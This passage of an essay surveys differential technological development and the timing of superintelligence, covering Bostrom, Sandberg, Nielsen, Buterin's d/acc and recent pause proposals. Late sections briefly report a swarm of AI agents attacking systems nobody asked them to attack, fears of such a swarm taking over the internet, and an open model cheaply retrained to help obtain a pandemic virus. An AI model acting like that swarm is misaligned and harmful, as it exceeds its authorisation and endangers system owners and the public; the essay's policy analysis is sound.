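| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Methods of making dangerous pathogens more transmissible |
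| Safety | Modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits at less risk | Solar power instead of fossil fuels |

The line between safety and defence is not sharp. Sandberg, for example, counts seat belts as defensive although they are part of the car. Substitutes are the more important addition. A good substitute removes much of the reason to want the dangerous technology, and it can help even after that technology has spread, as clean energy does. Sandbrink and colleagues took their model from climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies as substitutes. The preprint's abstract presents the approach as one way to find policy options, which would then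 need a broader assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops Bostrom's term.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its size, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead to the right direction. He called his programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin wants people to build tools that favour defenders and don't require anyone to hand more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims support each other, because people tend to end up under the rule of the strongest where attack is easy.

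Buterin (2025) restates the idea in *d/acc* by imagining a new virus that appears in 2042, in a world that has not had to slow biotechnology down. Air filters already keep transmission low. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the virus, and within weeks any modern medical facility will be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

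Buterin admitted in 2025 that his first essay had offered no specific way to slow dangerous technologies, beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He said the most compelling criticism came from people in AI safety, who thought superintelligence might be only about six years away. In terms of the invented example, speeding up defence is not enough if the danger comes in year 6 and the fastest defence takes ten years. Buterin responded by supporting legal liability for harm done with AI. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He still puts most of his effort into defence, but he accepts that it may not be ready in time.

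### Telling protection from danger

To apply the strategy, people must be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Nielsen is much less sure about foresight, and doubts whether differential technological development is defined well enough to be a useful category. He has found that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive, with each side considering its answer obvious.

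Nielsen's best example of an apparently defensive technology that could increase risk is the missile shield that President Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s. Each superpower was holding back partly because it feared retaliation, and many analysts argued that a shield would reduce that fear and so make its owner more likely to strike first. The Soviet Union might also have responded rashly. Bostrom thought surveillance would reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless somebody designs it very differently. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on the whole.

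Past misjudgments give further reason for modesty about predicting how technologies will be used. Sandberg recounts that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Sandberg also describes the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, whose 1960s work on surfaces that don't reflect radar seemed so unimportant to military censors that they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

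Sandberg replies that foresight is unreliable but still possible. He thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, when engineers improve it in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe the effects. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He also favours protective technologies that act directly on the problem. This criterion helps to explain Nielsen's cases. An air filter removes a virus however people respond to it, but the effect of a missile shield depends on how two governments react, and the effect of surveillance depends on who controls it. The objection is therefore strong against technologies that work through other people's strategic choices, but fairly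 weak against filters, vaccines and disease detection.

Encryption is Sandberg's clearest example of the strategy. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption systems in use when he wrote, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others were racing to deploy quantum-safe systems before such a computer existed. He lists encryption in general among the technologies whose value people still dispute, but the value of replacing encryption that is about to fail is easier to judge than the value of adding new encryption.

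Even here the research is hard to sort into protective and dangerous parts. Cryptographers gain confidence in a new system by trying to break it, so work on the defence can also produce attacks. Such an attack is a helpful warning if nobody uses the system yet, but a threat if banks already depend on it. The timing is also more demanding than in the simple example, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages and read them once the computer exists. If a message must stay secret for ten years and the computer arrives in year 15, its sender needs the new encryption by year 5.

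Because of his doubts, Nielsen recommends that funders regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work still reduces risk, and that they get independent judgements from diverse sources. He suggests that prediction markets might help, along with historical studies of technologies that turned out unexpectedly well or badly. This is good advice for a long research programme, which a funder can redirect. It offers less protection where one publication is enough to spread a dangerous method, because other people will already know the method by the time the evaluators change their minds.

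### Changing the order

People have deliberately sped up technologies before. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor models because international rivalry drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging case. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early support can make a technology cheap enough to spread without further help. However, people buy solar panels because they produce electricity every day, and a defence against a disaster that has never happened may not attract buyers in the same way.

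Speeding up a technology also requires less agreement than banning one, since a useful defence needs only one willing funder. If each of ten funders independently has a 20% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one supports it is about 89%. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful project that looks protective, so having many funders helps only if most of them can tell the difference.

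People also tend to object more to cutting funding than to adding it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) quotes Buterin on an experiment that distributed money to public projects according to people's contributions. Buterin proposed letting participants also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many of them hated it. Sandberg likewise expects researchers to welcome new money for protective work and to resist cuts. These are good reasons to put more effort into speeding up defence, but they don't show that defence alone will be enough.

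Sandberg uses three conditions from the science-policy scholars Sarewitz and Nelson to judge which defences funding can speed up. The technology itself should largely provide the link between problem and solution, success should be measurable without much controversy, and researchers should be improving a technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three conditions. The shield against nanobots in Bostrom's main example fails the third because there was no existing technical core to improve, so differential development is least practical for the danger he ranked first.

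### Who will pay for protection?

Bostrom expected markets to supply too little safety from existential risk. Nielsen explains in more detail when markets supply safety well. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three crashed in its first year. It never really recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Customers could see the danger and were exposed to it themselves, so making aircraft safer was profitable. Nielsen thinks markets do badly when a harm is delayed, widely shared, hard to measure, or borne by people who didn't buy the product.

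Nielsen counts refrigerator makers' switch from ammonia to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a success for the market because it reduced the danger to refrigerator owners. But CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, which no individual buyer had a reason to protect, and governments had to deal with the problem by treaty.

The undersupply of protection is a reason for governments and charities to pay for it, not an objection to the strategy. Nielsen mentions taxes on risk, similar to a carbon tax, whose revenue might fund protective technologies. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hacks that equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give many firms a reason to improve their security. Bostrom noted that measures against engineered plagues would also help with ordinary epidemics, and were probably worth the money even without counting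 existential risk.

These answers work better for biological and computer security than for dangers with no everyday counterpart. Governments acted on acid rain and the ozone layer after scientists had measured the damage. No one could measure the damage from extinction beforehand, so officials would have to spend the money based on a forecast.

### Who decides?

Nielsen also objects that the strategy assumes the cure for technology is more technology. He argues that even when an advance helps attackers and defenders equally, it shifts power within a society towards people who understand and control technology and away from everyone else. For many people, technology is something that others do to them. In his notes on Buterin, Nielsen broadly groups d/acc with other forms of technocratic capitalism, although he finds it less prone to grand central plans.

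Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint that the dominant approach to existential risk is undemocratic, partly because it suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the danger. This is a serious problem for differential development because the experts best able to say which research is protective often work for the organisations that would profit from the answer, and a company can describe almost any product as defensive. Cremer and Kemp also want the field to consider the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe, which would include the force that Bostrom was prepared to use to slow the spread of nanotechnology.

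Buterin's decentralised version is the best reply. He points out that central authorities can themselves be a source of risk, and cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. People who own an air tester and can inspect its software depend less on officials' judgement. But decentralisation mainly affects who controls the finished tools, and a small number of funders and engineers would still decide which tools to develop.

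Relinquishment would also involve rule by experts, because experts would have had to tell Joy's inspectors what to look for. Under either policy, legislatures could set the priorities, and the independent judges whom Nielsen recommends could include people from outside the technical fields. That would answer much of the complaint about who decides, but would not satisfy people who want less technology altogether, because slowing only the most dangerous kinds leaves the rest free to grow.

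## Does the strategy say to speed up AI or to slow it down?

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence sooner. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, but in his passage on differential development he named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on it as differential development. He wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. Fashion may explain part of the change, but people also disagree about the harms and benefits of waiting.

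### The 2002 case for an early superintelligence

Bostrom argued that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", and that a superintelligence that worked properly would reduce other dangers. It could advise on policy and would speed up nanotechnology, and he expected this faster development to shorten the period of vulnerability to dangerous replicators. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. However, he allowed that it might be better to have nanotechnology first if uploading human minds is a safer route to superintelligence than AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

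An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of existential disaster, but that developing superintelligence first would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2%.

Nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%

Superintelligence first: 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 12%

The advantage disappears if hurrying makes superintelligence more dangerous. If the risk from superintelligence rose from 10% to 18%, the total risk would be about 20%, slightly worse than with the other order. Bostrom's point that people must face this danger eventually doesn't restore the advantage, because the size of the danger may depend on when they face it.

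Nielsen questions the 2% instead. He replies that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Bostrom assumed that faster progress would shorten the gap between danger and defence, but a single laboratory can build a replicator, while a defence has to cover the whole world. A superintelligence might design both in a week, and people could still need years to install the defence. Nielsen nevertheless finds it at least plausible that superintelligence will prove essential for protection, a prospect he calls unsettling.

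### State risk and step risk

Bostrom clarified the trade-off in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. An asteroid impact is a state risk because a civilisation that cannot deflect asteroids is more likely to be hit over 200 years than over 100. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence. Going faster doesn't necessarily reduce a step risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

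Waiting adds state risk but may lower the step risk, because engineers have longer to prepare. Suppose that all other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year and that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk. Launching today would then give a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If ten years of safety work cut the step risk to 8%, the chance after waiting would be 0.99 × 0.92, or about 91%, so waiting would be better. If that work cut the step risk only to 9.5%, the chance would be slightly below 90%, and waiting would be worse.

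In 2015 Nick Beckstead tried a similar calculation for Open Philanthropy, an American funder that wanted to know which sciences to speed up. He took his figures from a 2008 conference survey. Its median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which Bostrom cited in 2013, was 19%. AI accounted for 5 of those percentage points. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would end the non-AI risks. Getting AI five years earlier would remove about 0.8 points of non-AI risk, so the risk from AI would have to rise by about a sixth to cancel the gain.

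Beckstead considered a case where 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Each year sooner that AI arrived would then add 0.125 points of risk and remove about 0.16, which slightly favours speeding up. If ten years of research were enough to halve the risk, each year would add 0.25 points, which would favour slowing down. Beckstead concluded that the result is highly sensitive to quantities that are very hard to estimate. He had little confidence in the survey figures, and the model is now useful mainly for showing that a small change in them can reverse the advice.

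### How long should people now alive want to wait?

These calculations count only the survival of humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead counts the years of life that people already alive can expect. This is a person-affecting view, and he leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary ageing and disease.

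His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

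The threshold is high mainly because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33%, which is still far more risk than most people would accept from any other technology.

A better model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's version, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. People die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before a successful launch and m₁ of about 0.07% a year after it. The wait that gives the greatest life expectancy is

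t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
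| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because a year of waiting means more deaths and adds almost no safety. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because the risk soon becomes so low that there is little left to remove. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate to slow. However, if disaster is nearly certain and safety work achieves nothing, it is best never to launch.

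The formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting, and the person-affecting view matters most here. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, they should launch once it reaches about 19%. Another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of the population would die during it who would otherwise have survived the launch. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would not count those deaths as a reason to hurry. If other existential risks came to 0.1% a year, that person would wait until the risk from superintelligence was just under 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years, compared with nine under the person-affecting view.

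Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are old, ill or poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would make waiting less harmful and could justify a much longer delay. In his analysis, discounting future years usually favours a longer wait, but it favours a shorter one if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

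The best time to pause depends on when safety improves fastest. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), then rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. After another year or so of fairly fast progress, the gains would dwindle. Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause would come late, after developers have the capability but before they deploy it fully, and would often last between a few months and a few years. Speeding up the earlier work would sometimes be worthwhile, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

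This advice depends on an assumed burst of safety progress that nobody has yet measured. It also depends on somebody being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom acknowledges that leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead. If the later pause is unlikely, there is much less reason to hurry through the earlier stage.

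### Whose interests count?

The person-affecting view was already present in 2002, when Bostrom wrote that many people then alive wanted the chance to become posthuman. If their survival is a large part of what makes a future desirable, he argued, even a smooth transition 80 years later would count as a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive in 2002 would be dead. He called this condition "loaded" and declined to decide whether it holds. In a note, he suggested that the daily death toll, then 150,000 people, might be part of an existential disaster already under way. The 2026 paper, which puts the toll at 170,000, works out what follows if the condition holds.

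In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom has published the case for speed first and postponed the analysis that might count against it, even though his earlier work did much to direct attention to future generations. Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying that he was only exploring one view, but Häggström thinks a writer should take responsibility for choosing which analysis to put first when policymakers may act on the result.

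Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Many care about future generations, which a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out. He proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

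In online replies to other critics, Bostrom says he doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can usefully examine one part at a time, as he did with the impersonal view in his earlier papers. He adds that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations, so the person-affecting view is closer to how they make decisions. He accepts that concern for children favours a longer wait, but thinks concern for parents favours a shorter one.

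These replies justify writing the paper but don't make it a guide to policy, and Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis implies no particular policy. The replies also don't address consent, which is a problem for his analogy because a surgeon has to ask the patient. A long delay would impose deaths on people who hadn't agreed to it too, so a fair vote would have to offer both options.

Bostrom says in a note that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. An online critic noticed that the simple model would then approve of a launch certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Many people who would share a gamble with everyone else would refuse to sacrifice most of the population for a few survivors, but the model treats the two cases the same because it only averages life expectancies.

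### Slowing capabilities so that safety can catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

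Amodei's plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

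Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, although Amodei wants to slow down before anyone has built the advanced system, and Bostrom would pause afterwards.

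So far the slowdown is small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws that limit its speed. Anthropic has adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

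However, the 14-day rule is a small example of differential development, because Anthropic may still use the new model for safety research during the wait. How much this helps depends on how much safety research a new model can do in two weeks.

A company that proposes limits on its industry has its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

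### Restraint and its dangers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more general argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that disaster follows if safety research needs more time than developers allow, so anyone who admits this could happen and still opposes all restraint is planning to die in that case. He thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain AI a good deal, and that people should at least build the capacity for restraint now so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse.

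Carlsmith finds it harder to say which kinds of restraint would work. The most capable AI systems need huge amounts of computing power from a specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to control AI that they would not have had with Bostrom's nanobots. But research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and each improvement lets people do more with any computers that governments don't control. An agreement that halts progress is also easier to design than one that lets safety research continue and allows new systems once they are safe enough. Rival countries might have to share secrets to judge whether a system is safe enough.

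He also thinks restraint could make matters worse. International control might concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or restraint might help authoritarian states overtake democracies. Bostrom adds that a pause may come too early and discredit later ones, or drive the work into secret military programmes. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities could leap suddenly and more dangerously when it ended. These risks are reasons to choose the timing and form of a pause carefully, but they count less against a short, late pause because most of them grow the longer a pause lasts.

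The present form of relinquishment goes much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban on research recalls Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of knowledge. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They believe that disaster is almost certain and that current safety work does little to prevent it. If they are right, Bostrom's own model supports them. But he fears that a tightly enforced ban could become permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere.

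### Does safety research keep up, and does it protect?

Any plan to let safety catch up assumes that safety research gains on capabilities during the extra time. AI systems now do part of both kinds of research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the question of whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If it makes both ten times faster, safety researchers get ten times as much done in a month but have a tenth of the time before the next dangerous system arrives, so they gain nothing unless somebody holds capabilities back. Carlsmith considers automated safety research very important because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he stresses that the amount of time still matters when AI does most of the work. Automation therefore makes a short pause more valuable if developers use their systems for safety research during it.

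Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, questions whether alignment research protects people at all. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their users intend and refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen believes nearly all of it also serves AI companies' business, because customers want obedient systems and governments want inoffensive ones. He calls it "market-supplied safety" and thinks it speeds up AI development. That would in turn speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, which even a perfectly obedient system could help someone find.

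Nielsen doubts that safeguards inside the system can prevent this. He cites researchers who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. He compares the problem to fire, which people made less dangerous by changing building materials, installing alarms and writing fire codes, rather than by making matches that can't burn houses. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants similar protection against the technologies that AI may uncover, but he warns that building it is slower and more expensive than alignment research and that there is little market incentive to do so.

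The comparison works well for misuse but poorly for loss of control, because a badly aligned superintelligence, unlike a match, would have goals and could work against whatever defences people built. Nielsen accepts that AI systems must not go rogue, but he treats this as one case of a wider problem. A safety measure can also be profitable and still protect people, just as airlines profit from aircraft that don't crash. His argument is more convincing about alignment methods that mainly make a product easier to sell. For those methods, the extra safety has to be weighed against faster AI development, and nobody can reliably measure either.
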